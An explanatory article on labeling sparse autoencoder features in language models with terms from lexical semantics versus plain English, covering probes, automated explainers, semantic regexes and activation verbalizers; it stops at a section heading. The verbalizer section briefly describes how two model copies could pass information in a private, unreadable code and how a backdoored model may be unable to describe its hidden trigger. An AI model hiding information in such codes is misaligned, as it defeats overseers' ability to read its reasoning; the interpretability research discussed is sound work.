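# Whether theories of word meaning should supply the vocabulary for labeling language model features

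## How language model features are found and how linguists classify words

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a language model as it turns input text into output text. One branch splits this internal activity into thousands of units, called features, and gives each a short label describing what it responds to. Linguists have classified words by form and meaning for much longer, using technical terms such as lexeme, sense and semantic field. Some interpretability researchers want to label features with these terms, while others prefer ordinary English, categories found in the model itself, or newly coined words.

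One feature of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, illustrates the choice. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their labels and example texts, lists it as "colors and color-related words". The feature responds most strongly, at 19.79, to *red* in a sentence about tweezers that come in two colors. It also responds strongly to *green*, *blue*, *black*, *white* and *yellow*. It responds more weakly to *gold* in the name of a computer power supply (6.31) and to *white* as a description of people (3.64). It also responds to *iva* (5.14), the end of *sativa*, which has nothing to do with color.

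The label for this feature could be a list of strings ("red", "green", "blue" and a few more), but that list would miss *ivory*, which gets a weak response of 3.95. It could be the single word *color*, or the category "color terms", which includes *ivory* but doesn't show that the response is weak. It could also be a sentence such as "names of colors, mostly when they describe how an object looks". Each label leads to different predictions about how the feature will respond to the next text the model reads.

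English labels alone can fail to show how two features differ. A feature in the model's first layer is labeled "references to colors", and Neuronpedia lists *colors*, *colours*, *color* and *coloring* as the tokens it makes more likely in the output. These are forms of the word *color* rather than names of hues. A feature in layer 10 is labeled "elements that pertain to colors and color combinations", and Neuronpedia lists *purple*, *orange*, *yellow* and *blue* as the tokens it promotes.

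### Tokens, activations and features

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. The color feature, for instance, responds to *oured* because the software had split *coloured* in two.

For each token the model holds a long list of numbers, the activation vector, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

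$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention's output is added. The MLP part, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and in GPT-2 Small it is 768 numbers long.

Labeling single neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, would be simplest, but it works badly because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping directions. This works only if few of the concepts are active at once, since otherwise they would interfere with each other.

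So researchers look for directions in a model's internal activity instead of neurons. Each such direction, called a feature, is more or less active on each token, and researchers treat it as a unit to explain. Barez and colleagues tie a feature to a concept only if its activation predicts the concept and changing the feature changes the model's behavior accordingly. They also allow that a concept may have no natural human description. If many features represent such concepts, labeling them is a problem even before researchers choose a vocabulary.

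### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activity from a few active features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a compact version. Let $x$ be the activation vector at one token. An encoder turns it into a list of coefficients $c$, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

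$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Each row $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ is one direction. The encoder measures how far $x$ points along each direction, adds an offset from $b$, and sets any negative result to zero (the ReLU step). This gives one coefficient per feature, and nearly all of them are zero. The 19.79 for *red* is one of these coefficients. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results.

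Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the coefficients times a constant $\alpha$, and it penalizes activity. A feature with a coefficient of 2 adds $2\alpha$ to the loss, so activating it lowers the total loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than $2\alpha$. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every direction to match, with no gain in sparsity.

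The full set of directions is called the dictionary, a term from signal processing. For the GPT-2 Small features in layers 0 and 10, it has 24,576 entries, or 32 for every number in the residual stream. The term is slightly misleading here because the entries have no definitions. Each entry is a direction with an index number, and its label comes later from another source.

Many newer SAEs use separate matrices for the encoder and the decoder. Some keep only the $k$ largest coefficients at each token, and some learn a threshold for each feature below which it counts as off. Google DeepMind used thresholds for the features it published for its Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia lists one of these features as "references to color and color-related concepts". It promotes *color*, *Color*, *COLOR* and the Spanish *colores*.

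The loss used to train an SAE does not measure meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether an SAE has recovered a particular structure must be tested separately. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random numbers. SAEs also have known failures, including absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. A dictionary is therefore one way to divide up the model's activity, and probably not the only good one.

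The features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are not arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe features and then predict their activity from the descriptions. By this test, SAE features were easier to describe than single neurons, random directions or the output of older statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. They also found a feature that responds only to apostrophes, but not to all of them, because two other features respond to the apostrophes in forms like *we'll* and *don't*. "Apostrophes" would be a natural label for any of the three, but it would be too broad.

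### Probes, control tasks and selectivity

An SAE finds features without preset categories, and people name them afterward. For a probe, a researcher instead picks a category in advance, such as noun or past tense, and trains a simple classifier to predict it from the model's activations. If the classifier does well on words it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the category in some form. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.

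But high accuracy can be misleading, because a probe with enough capacity might identify each word and memorize its correct answer. The result would then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the language model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. Their real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so *red* might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. These tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorizing its tag.

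Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, Hewitt and Liang got these figures (in percent, with selectivity in points):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with a hidden layer does nearly as well on random tags, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence that the model's activations are organized by part of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so it is not obvious which layer represents parts of speech better.

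Even a selective probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations, which leaves open whether the model itself makes any use of it. One follow-up is to erase the property and watch what happens. If $w$ is the direction that the probe relies on, the erased vector is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This removes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then does much worse at a related task, it was probably using the information. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance doesn't show that the model wasn't using the information, since it may hold the same information elsewhere. Erasure is also rarely precise and can damage neighboring information.

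### How features get their labels

Each dictionary has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which means that, by GPT-4's scoring, they account for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

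Automated interpretability still follows that plan, with SAE features in place of neurons. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls the three models involved the subject, the explainer and the evaluator. The subject is the model whose features need labels. The explainer reads texts on which a feature was active and writes a label. The evaluator tries to predict from the label where the feature will be active.

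Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of this pipeline. They ran the subject model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded when each feature was active. For each feature the explainer then saw 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked. To grade the result, the evaluator can do any of several jobs:

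- In simulation, the older method, it predicts how strongly the feature responds at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
- In detection it decides whether a whole passage activates the feature.
- In fuzzing it sees a passage with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place.

For the label "color words" and a passage about glossy red lips, detection requires the evaluator to say that the passage matches the label. Fuzzing also requires it to accept a mark on *red* and reject one on *lips*.

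A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on *stop* after *don't* or *won't*. The label "the word *stop*" covers every case but also many wrong ones, while "*stop* after *don't*" is always right but misses the cases after *won't*. The label depends heavily on which passages the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples leads to specific labels that fit only the strongest cases, while examples spread evenly across the range of strengths can lead to labels too vague to be useful. The five strongest passages for the GPT-2 color feature contain *red* four times and *green* once, so someone who saw only those would not learn about the power supply.

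Some features are also easier to understand from their effect on the model's output than from the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. A label based only on those inputs would leave out this effect.

The scores are unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the label, and compared the effects with those of changing the SAE's design. On the small model Pythia-160M, the random sample accounted for 59 percent of the variation in simulation scores, and the SAE's design for less than 7 percent. They also measured the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features. When they only paraphrased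 the labels, this share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection on their two models, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. If a paraphrase can change a fuzzing score that much, a small lead in fuzzing for one style of label is weak evidence that the style is better.

The pipeline does not depend on what language the labels are written in. Boggust and colleagues changed little more than the explainer's instructions to get semantic regexes, which are labels in a small formal language. The basic units of this language are exact strings, lexemes and semantic fields, and the last two terms come from linguistics.

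### The linguists' vocabulary

Lexicography is the making of dictionaries, which includes deciding how many meanings of *red* to print, in what order, and for which readers. Lexical semantics is the theory of word meaning. It covers what a meaning is, how the meanings of one word are related, and how words relate to each other. A dictionary maker can split a meaning in two because learners will find that helpful, but a theorist needs a reason based on the language itself. Proposals for feature labels borrow from both fields, and the source of a distinction matters because one made for the convenience of dictionary users is not evidence about how people or machines organize words.

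A word form is a word as it appears in a text, so *color*, *colors* and *colored* are three word forms. Features can be this fine-grained or finer. For GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists a first-layer feature that promotes *colors* most strongly, another whose top token is *color*, and a third whose top token is *Color*. Few linguists would count *color* and *Color* as different word forms.

A lexeme is the abstract word behind a set of inflected forms. Linguists write it in capitals, so the noun COLOR has the forms *color* and *colors*. The verb COLOR is a separate lexeme, with the forms *color*, *colors*, *colored* and *coloring*. *Colorful* belongs to a third, because the ending *-ful* makes a new word, while *-s* only inflects an existing one. The British spelling *colour* belongs to the same lexeme as *color*, but the Spanish *colores*, which the Gemma feature promotes alongside *colors*,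 belongs to a different one because it is a word in another language. Researchers can test whether models keep track of lexemes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) contrasts two ways a model might group words: *walk* with *walked*, which share a lexeme, or *walked* with *jumped*, which share an ending.

A sense is one of the distinct meanings that a dictionary lists for a word. *Red* can be a hue, a communist, or, in the phrase *in the red*, a state of debt. One string can thus cover several senses, and a label that names the sense may promise too much. GPT-2 Small has a feature with the label "references to the color blue". Among the tokens it promotes most, Neuronpedia lists *prints*, *berry* and *grass*, which would complete *blueprints*, *blueberry* and *bluegrass*. That looks at least as much like a feature for the string "blue" as one for the color. (How many senses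 a word has, and whether the question has a definite answer, is a matter of long dispute among linguists.)

A semantic field is a set of words that divide up one area of meaning. The German linguist Jost Trier set out the theory in a 1931 study of German words for the intellect. He held that a word gets its meaning from its neighbors in the field, so a change in one word's meaning shifts the others. For example, before *orange* became an English color name around the sixteenth century, *red* and *yellow* covered the hues between them, so each had a slightly wider meaning than it does now. Trier assumed that fields have no gaps or overlaps. Later linguists dropped that assumption, and many now use the term for any group of words on one subject, which puts *dye*, *paint* and *pigment* in the field of color. The two definitions give different labels for the feature from the opening example,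 which responds mainly to hues but promotes *hue*, *pigment* and *dye*.

Hyponymy is the "is a kind of" relation. The British linguist John Lyons made it central to his account of word meaning in *Structural Semantics* (1963) and *Semantics* (1977). *Crimson* is a hyponym of *red*, and *red* is a hyponym of *color*, which makes *color* a hypernym of *red*. The relation is transitive, so crimson is also a kind of color. A field in the loose sense has no such ordering. *Dye* belongs to the same field as *color*, but a dye is not a kind of color. The difference matters for labels because "kinds of color" and "words to do with color" pick out different tokens.

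Componential analysis treats a word's meaning as a bundle of smaller components, and words differ because their bundles differ. In the textbook example, *man* breaks down into human, adult and male, while *boy* is human, male and not adult. Among color words, *to redden* is become plus red, and *crimson* is color plus red plus deep. This looks much like the SAE's decoder, which also builds a whole from a few parts in a fixed set. The similarity may be limited, because components in the classic theory are mostly either present or absent, whereas a feature can be active at 19.79 or at 3.64, and a token's activation vector has to carry information about its context as well as the word. Linguists also have separate objections to components.

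WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller and a team at Princeton began building in the 1980s, puts several of these ideas into machine-readable form. It groups words that share a sense into synonym sets, such as *crimson*, *ruby* and *deep red*. A hypernym link connects this set to the more general set for *red*, and further links lead up to *color*. A word with several senses belongs to several sets, so *ruby* the gemstone is in a different set from *ruby* the color. Researchers often compare language models with WordNet because it is free and easy to process by computer, but it is part dictionary and part theory, so it offers only one account of how English word meaning is structured.

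### Three separate questions

Even when linguists have a good category for something, we have to answer at least three separate questions before concluding that we should label features with it.

Selective probes can provide evidence about whether models group tokens the way linguists' categories do, as can experiments that change a feature and observe the output. A model might group *color* and *colors* together, as a lexeme does, split them into separate features, or do both in different layers.

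Whether the categories make useful labels depends on who reads the labels and for what purpose. "Color terms" is short, and most people would correctly predict from it that the GPT-2 feature responds to *green*, so it can be a good label even though no linguist's category contains *iva*. Conversely, a category might match the model closely but mean nothing to an engineer searching the labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish between a description that predicts what a feature does, an account of what the model computes, and success at a practical task. They point out that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even after the explanation of it has failed.

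Category labels can hide differences in how a feature responds to the same word. The GPT-2 feature responds to *white* at 14.32 in a passage about a yellow tint on white things, and at 3.64 where the word describes people. The label "color terms" covers both uses and doesn't record the difference. A researcher working from the labels would have no reason to look for it, and a high score for the label would, if anything, make them less likely to look.

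## The case for labels built from lexemes and semantic fields

Boggust and colleagues, a group from MIT and Apple, have made the fullest case for labels built from linguistic categories. They argue that plain English is poorly suited to labels because an explainer model writing freely often produces vague or padded sentences, and may use different words for two features that do the same thing. They therefore have the explainer write semantic regexes. (A regex, or regular expression, is a formula programmers use to search text for a pattern, such as four digits in a row.) The explainer has only a few kinds of unit to choose from, so it is more likely to give similar features similar labels, and a program can then compare labels across a whole model.

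### The complaint about prose

The complaint about vagueness goes back to labels for single neurons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the explanations that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI, all with scores of at least 0.8. They treated a label $E$ as standing for a set of strings, $[\![E]\!]$. The label is right if the neuron $a$ is active on a string $q$ exactly when $q$ belongs to that set:

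$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!]$$

On average, the neurons responded to 64 percent of the test strings that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50 percent of the strings that the neurons responded to. A neuron labeled "color-related words" responded in a sentence about a violet and pink sky but did not respond to *magenta* in a sentence about a garden.

These labels scored high because the scoring method rarely detects a label that is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to *2000* and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. The label looks perfect unless one of the random five contains *2001*.

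Prose labels are also ambiguous about which strings they cover. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark. More than 30 percent of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could be Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. Someone reading a list of labels can't ask for clarification, as they could in conversation. A restricted, less ambiguous form of English might help, but readers would need training to interpret it, so the argument goes that researchers may as well use an existing formalism with exact rules, such as a programming language.

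Recent prose labels have the same problem. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a newer method for writing them, includes a Gemma 2 feature described as firing on "words and phrases related to taming or domesticating". The examples are *tame*, *taming*, *tamed*, *domesticate* and a few phrases containing *taming* or *tamed*. Nearly all of them use a form of one verb, and we can't tell from the label whether *housebroken* would activate the feature. An explainer that writes semantic regexes has to choose between the lexeme *tame*, the two lexemes *tame* and *domesticate*, and a whole semantic field. A researcher can then test that choice, which may be wrong.

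Prose labels can be wordier than semantic regexes. For a feature that responds to the string *54*, the prose method produced a label about the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events", while the semantic regex is `[:symbol 54:]`. The main example in Boggust and colleagues' conference talk is a feature that responds to *covered* and *covering* in phrases like "journalists who covered the story". Its prose label describes "verbs related to journalism that denote the act of covering or reporting", often in a critical context, so a reader might reasonably expect *reported* to activate the feature too. The structured label names only the verb *cover* and the topic of journalism.

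Prose labels can be inconsistent. Two Gemma features in different layers respond to the token *Advertisement*. One got the prose label "the word Advertisement" and the other "advertisement markers", but both got the semantic regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. Researchers who trace how features work together in a circuit want to find such duplicates, because merging them makes the circuit simpler. A single feature can also get different descriptions. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature that a person had labeled as verbs to do with the human body, while the automatic label described physical actions involving force or effort. On a closer look, the feature seemed to respond to verbs that take a body part as an argument, as *shrug* takes *shoulders*.

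Researchers can also count fixed units across labels, which they couldn't do directly with prose labels. Boggust and colleagues labeled about 1,000 features in every layer of GPT-2 Small and of Gemma 2 2B, and their public viewer has nearly 26,000 structured labels for each of two Gemma dictionaries. The average number of units per label rises from early layers to late ones, and fields become more common while lexemes become rarer. They read this as a sign that later features are more complex and more abstract. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels, so the counts reflect the features only as accurately as its labels do.

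### The grammar

The language has three basic units and four ways to modify or combine them. If $S$ stands for any semantic regex, $X$ for a piece of text and $C$ for a topic, the whole grammar is:

```
S  =  [:symbol X:]          the exact string X
S  =  [:lexeme X:]          X and its "syntactic variants"
S  =  [:field X:]           X and its "semantic variants"
S  =  @{:context C:}(S)     S, but only where the topic is C
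S  =  S S                   one pattern, then another (sequence)
S  =  S|S                   either pattern (alternation)
S  =  S?                    the pattern or nothing (optional)
```

$X$ can be part of a word, a word or a phrase. Since each $S$ on the right can itself be a combination, labels can grow to any length, although the explainer's instructions ask for the simplest one that fits. Four labels built around *color* show how the pieces work:

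- `[:lexeme color:]` matches *color*, *colors*, *colored* and *coloring*. It excludes *red* and *blue*, which are different words.
- `[:field color:]` matches *red*, *orange* and *blue*, and excludes words with no connection to color. The explainer's instructions define a field as a phrase "and its semantic variants", so by that wording it also matches the word *color* itself.
- `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches *blue* in "a blue state" and *green* in "Green Party". It excludes "blue skies" and "green apple".
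- `[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]` matches "black and white" and "green or yellow". It excludes either color on its own, and also "black, white", which has no conjunction.

The optional marker allows for words that come and go. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

The explainer writes a label after reading the ten passages in which the feature was most active, with every token above 30 percent of the feature's maximum highlighted. It looks first for an exact phrase, then for variants of one word, then for related meanings. It adds a context only if all the passages share a topic that the label doesn't already imply. The GPT-2 color feature peaks at 19.79, so the cutoff would be about 5.9. *Gold* in the name of the power supply, at 6.31, would be highlighted if that passage were among the ten. The stray *iva*,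 *ivory*, and the *white* that describes people would all fall below the cutoff. The explainer would probably write `[:field color:]` without having seen the weak responses that make the feature hard to label.

Even an explainer that saw differences in degree could not write them down, because a text either matches a semantic regex or it doesn't. The grammar also has no "not", so it cannot express "colors, except when they describe people". A sequence cannot show which of its parts activates the feature. In one worked example from the explainer's instructions, the feature responds to *the* between a multiplier and an amount, as in "three times the rate". The sample answer is a number, then the symbol *times the*, then an amount, so someone who reads only the label would not know that *the* is the active word. Programmers' regexes can match one thing only when another comes before or after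 it, and a similar notation could probably fix this.

### Where the units came from

Boggust and colleagues based each unit on a kind of pattern that interpretability researchers had already observed, not on a theory of word meaning. Some features respond to one string, others to a word in its various forms, and others to words with related meanings. For the second and third kinds, they borrowed the names "lexeme" and "field" from linguistics. They expect to add and change units as researchers learn more about features.

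So the label language borrows much less from lexical semantics than its names suggest. Nothing in `[:field color:]` depends on Trier's theory of semantic fields. The language has no unit for a sense and no notation for hyponymy, though both are central to lexical semantics. Contexts can partly substitute for senses. In the journalism example, the context is meant to pick out *cover* in the sense of reporting. But a context is a topic, and a word can have several senses within one topic. An article about journalists could easily include "Snow covered the reporters' cars," which uses *cover* in a different sense.

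Most of the claimed advantages don't depend on linguistics either. Labels would be just as short and easy to compare if the three units had names like "exact", "forms" and "related". Evidence for using a formal language therefore isn't automatically evidence for this particular vocabulary.

The choice of units still matters, because every pattern has to fit into one of the three, and a pattern that researchers had not yet noticed has no unit of its own. People also tend to notice patterns they already have names for. For example, there is no unit for parts of speech, but a team of syntacticians might well have added one.

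An earlier labeling language relied much more on a ready-made vocabulary. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) started from a fixed list of concepts and combined them with "and", "or" and "not". They labeled each neuron, in an image model or a language model, with the formula that best matched its activity. A label can't express a concept that is missing from the list and can't be built from the others, whereas a semantic regex has a slot for any phrase. But a fixed list makes the search for a label well defined. The original search method could miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives a method that always finds it. A semantic regex has no such guarantee, because a language model proposes it after reading ten passages.

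### How the units differ from the linguists' concepts

In linguistics, a lexeme includes only the inflected forms of one word. The lexeme unit that Boggust and colleagues use is broader. It covers "syntactic variants", which they define loosely. Their example `[:lexeme color:]` mixes the noun COLOR with the verb COLOR. In another prompt, `[:lexeme irony:]` covers *irony*, *ironic* and *ironically*, which a linguist would count as three lexemes (a noun, an adjective and an adverb).

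The distinction between inflected forms and derived words matters for any feature that follows it. If a feature responded to *color* and *colors* but not to *colored*, a linguist could describe it exactly as the noun COLOR, while `[:lexeme color:]` would wrongly cover *colored* too. The labeling language could easily be improved by borrowing more of the theory, with one unit for inflected forms and another for derived words. Probing studies would need to test whether models make this distinction.

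The field unit is looser still. These examples come from Boggust and colleagues' paper and prompts, except for `[:field speed:]`, which is in the documentation for Apple's *Semantic Regex*, a software package that writes these labels:

| Label | What it matches | How the match relates to the label |
|---|---|---|
| `[:field flower:]` | *rose*, *daisy* | Kinds of flower |
| `[:field run:]` | *jog*, *sprint* | Kinds of running |
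| `[:field speed:]` | *quick*, *fast*, *quickly* | Words on one subject |
| `[:field last name:]` | A politician's surname | Names of individuals |
| `[:field human rights legislation:]` | "prohibits an individual from being sent back" | Topic of a passage |
| `[:field Capitalized Word:]` | *Staff* in "Chief of Staff" | Spelling |

The flower and running labels rely on hyponymy. The speed label fits the loose modern use of "semantic field", since *fast* is not a kind of speed. A capital letter has nothing to do with meaning. `[:field color:]` works under either definition, because hues are kinds of color and also divide up one area of meaning, so it doesn't show these differences.

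Deciding what belongs to a field is a further difficulty. *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions* (Huang, Amini and colleagues, 2024) studies an older kind of semantic regex, which programmers can use to find lines of text that mention a city or a celebrity. The pattern alone can't determine whether a string names a city, so the search relies on a database or a language model. An evaluator scoring the feature label `[:field color:]` likewise has to decide whether *ivory* or *pigment* counts, and a different evaluator might decide differently. The symbol unit is nearly as exact as critics of prose labels had asked for, but the field unit is an ordinary English phrase in formal brackets, so `[:field verbs used with body parts:]` would be no more precise than the same phrase in a prose label.

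### Kinds and named individuals

This looseness could lead to a wrong label. Suppose a feature responds to *Taylor Swift* and other musicians' names but not to *guitarist*, and the explainer labels it `[:field musician:]`. Anyone reading that label would expect *guitarist* to activate the feature too.

The label conflates two relations that English expresses with the same words. We say that both a guitarist and Taylor Swift are musicians, but a guitarist is a *kind* of musician, which makes *guitarist* a hyponym of *musician*, while Taylor Swift is a particular person. A hyponym can have hyponyms of its own, since a bass guitarist is a kind of guitarist, but nothing is a kind of Taylor Swift. WordNet has separate links for the two relations, so the distinction could have been borrowed along with the word "field".

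A finer label would match the names of musicians but not words for the occupation. The slot in a field accepts any phrase, so the explainer could already write `[:field musician name:]`. A new two-part notation, such as `musician.name`, would separate the category from the part of it that the feature responds to. A program could then collect every feature about musicians, or every feature that responds to names, without interpreting English phrases.

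But new notation may not be enough, because the explainer is given only passages in which the feature was active. If they all contain names of musicians, they don't show whether the word *guitarist* would also activate the feature, or whether *Serena Williams* would, in which case it might be a feature for celebrities. Finding out requires testing the feature on near misses. Ma et al., in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, do this by testing labels on sentences that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. They also find that a structured format, in which an explanation consists of separate components, improves the explanations.

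### Other structured descriptions

Boggust and colleagues suggest that other parts of a model, such as attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part), may need their own languages. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes a start by describing features in attention layers with formal rules. Fairly simple rules approximate some features reasonably well, but others are hard to describe with any concise rule.

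The semantic regex grammar does not seem to have a direct successor yet. The closest scheme from 2026, in *Beyond Token Scale*, is much coarser. A model reads ten strong activations of a feature and assigns the feature one of three levels. Level 0 means that no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten examples, and level 1 means that a rule about surface form alone explains at least eight. Level 2 means that a concept best explains at least six, and the feature passes only if no surface rule would be enough. The paper uses the share of 1,000 sampled features that pass to measure how many represent concepts.

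This is roughly the boundary between symbols and fields, but the two schemes treat names differently. *Beyond Token Scale* lists named entities among the surface rules, along with punctuation and markup. In a semantic regex, a name can fall under a field, the most abstract of the three units. A feature for musicians' names could therefore count as abstract in a semantic regex but as surface form in *Beyond Token Scale*.

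## The case for plain-language labels and for categories drawn from the model

Semantic regexes and the three levels in *Beyond Token Scale* both limit labels to kinds of pattern chosen in advance. Some researchers prefer ordinary English because it can describe patterns nobody planned for. Others think English is already too human a starting point. They would take the categories from the model itself, or coin new words for what they find there.

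### Why keep labels in English

English can express what a semantic regex can't, such as exceptions, differences in degree, and which word in a sequence activates the feature. A label for the GPT-2 color feature could be "names of colors, strongest when they describe how an object looks and weak when they describe people". For the feature that responds to *the* in "three times the rate", it could be "*the* between a multiplier and an amount".

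Explainer models have also learned English from a huge amount of text, but they have to learn the rules of a semantic regex from a prompt. The engineers who search the labels know English too, and even semantic regexes use English phrases in their fields.

Vagueness is the usual complaint about prose labels, and researchers can measure how much harm it does. EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier, which should have high recall (it covers most of the text that activates the feature) and high precision (it covers little else). A label like "words related to color" would probably have high recall but low precision, and researchers can find that out without writing the label as a formula.

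A label may also be bad because the explainer wrote it poorly, even when plain English could describe the feature well. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, describe a feature that shares its automatic label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", with 50 other features. When they had a model write texts to fit this label, only 2 percent of the texts activated the feature. With a different label, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", 100 percent did. Both labels are in plain English, so the language didn't cause the first one's low score, though they chose this example because it is extreme.

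### Turning activity directly into text

The standard explainer works from example passages. A verbalizer is a language model trained to take another model's activity directly as input and describe it. Several appeared in 2026, and they are the best evidence so far that free prose can capture much of what a model represents.

The most elaborate comes from the AI company Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They give one copy, the verbalizer (AV), a fixed prompt in which an activation vector $h$ takes the place of one token. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The other copy, the reconstructor (AR), reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Training makes the error small:

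$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

This is the same reconstruction error used for an SAE, but with English text in place of the sparse coefficients. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer generates several descriptions of an activation and training makes the ones that lead to a good reconstruction more likely.

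Success is measured as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right. The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three of Anthropic's Claude models, so a few hundred words of English can be enough to recover most of an activation vector, at least for another copy of the same model.

The two copies could have reached that score with a private code, since the loss doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Before the main training, however, they had taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by Claude. In some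 early runs without this step, the text became garbled while the score rose. English can therefore carry most of the information, but training for the score alone doesn't necessarily produce readable English.

The descriptions can be useful even when nobody knows what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Anthropic's researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A fixed list of categories would probably not have included "the user's real first language is Russian".

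The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more often true than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more reliable. They advise reading the descriptions for their themes. This advice is reasonable for an investigator who can check the descriptions against a transcript, but it poorly suits feature labels, which may need to distinguish *color* from *colors*.

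A verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations. The researchers don't know how common such cases are.

The prose descriptions are not entirely free of imposed categories either. The prompt that produced Claude's summaries asked for the four or five features most important for predicting the next words, and offered ten types as inspiration, including syntactic constraints, register and genre. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases". The summaries' style, short paragraphs with bold headings, survived the later training, so a habit of describing everything in terms of syntax and genre might survive too.

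### Verbalizers applied to SAE features

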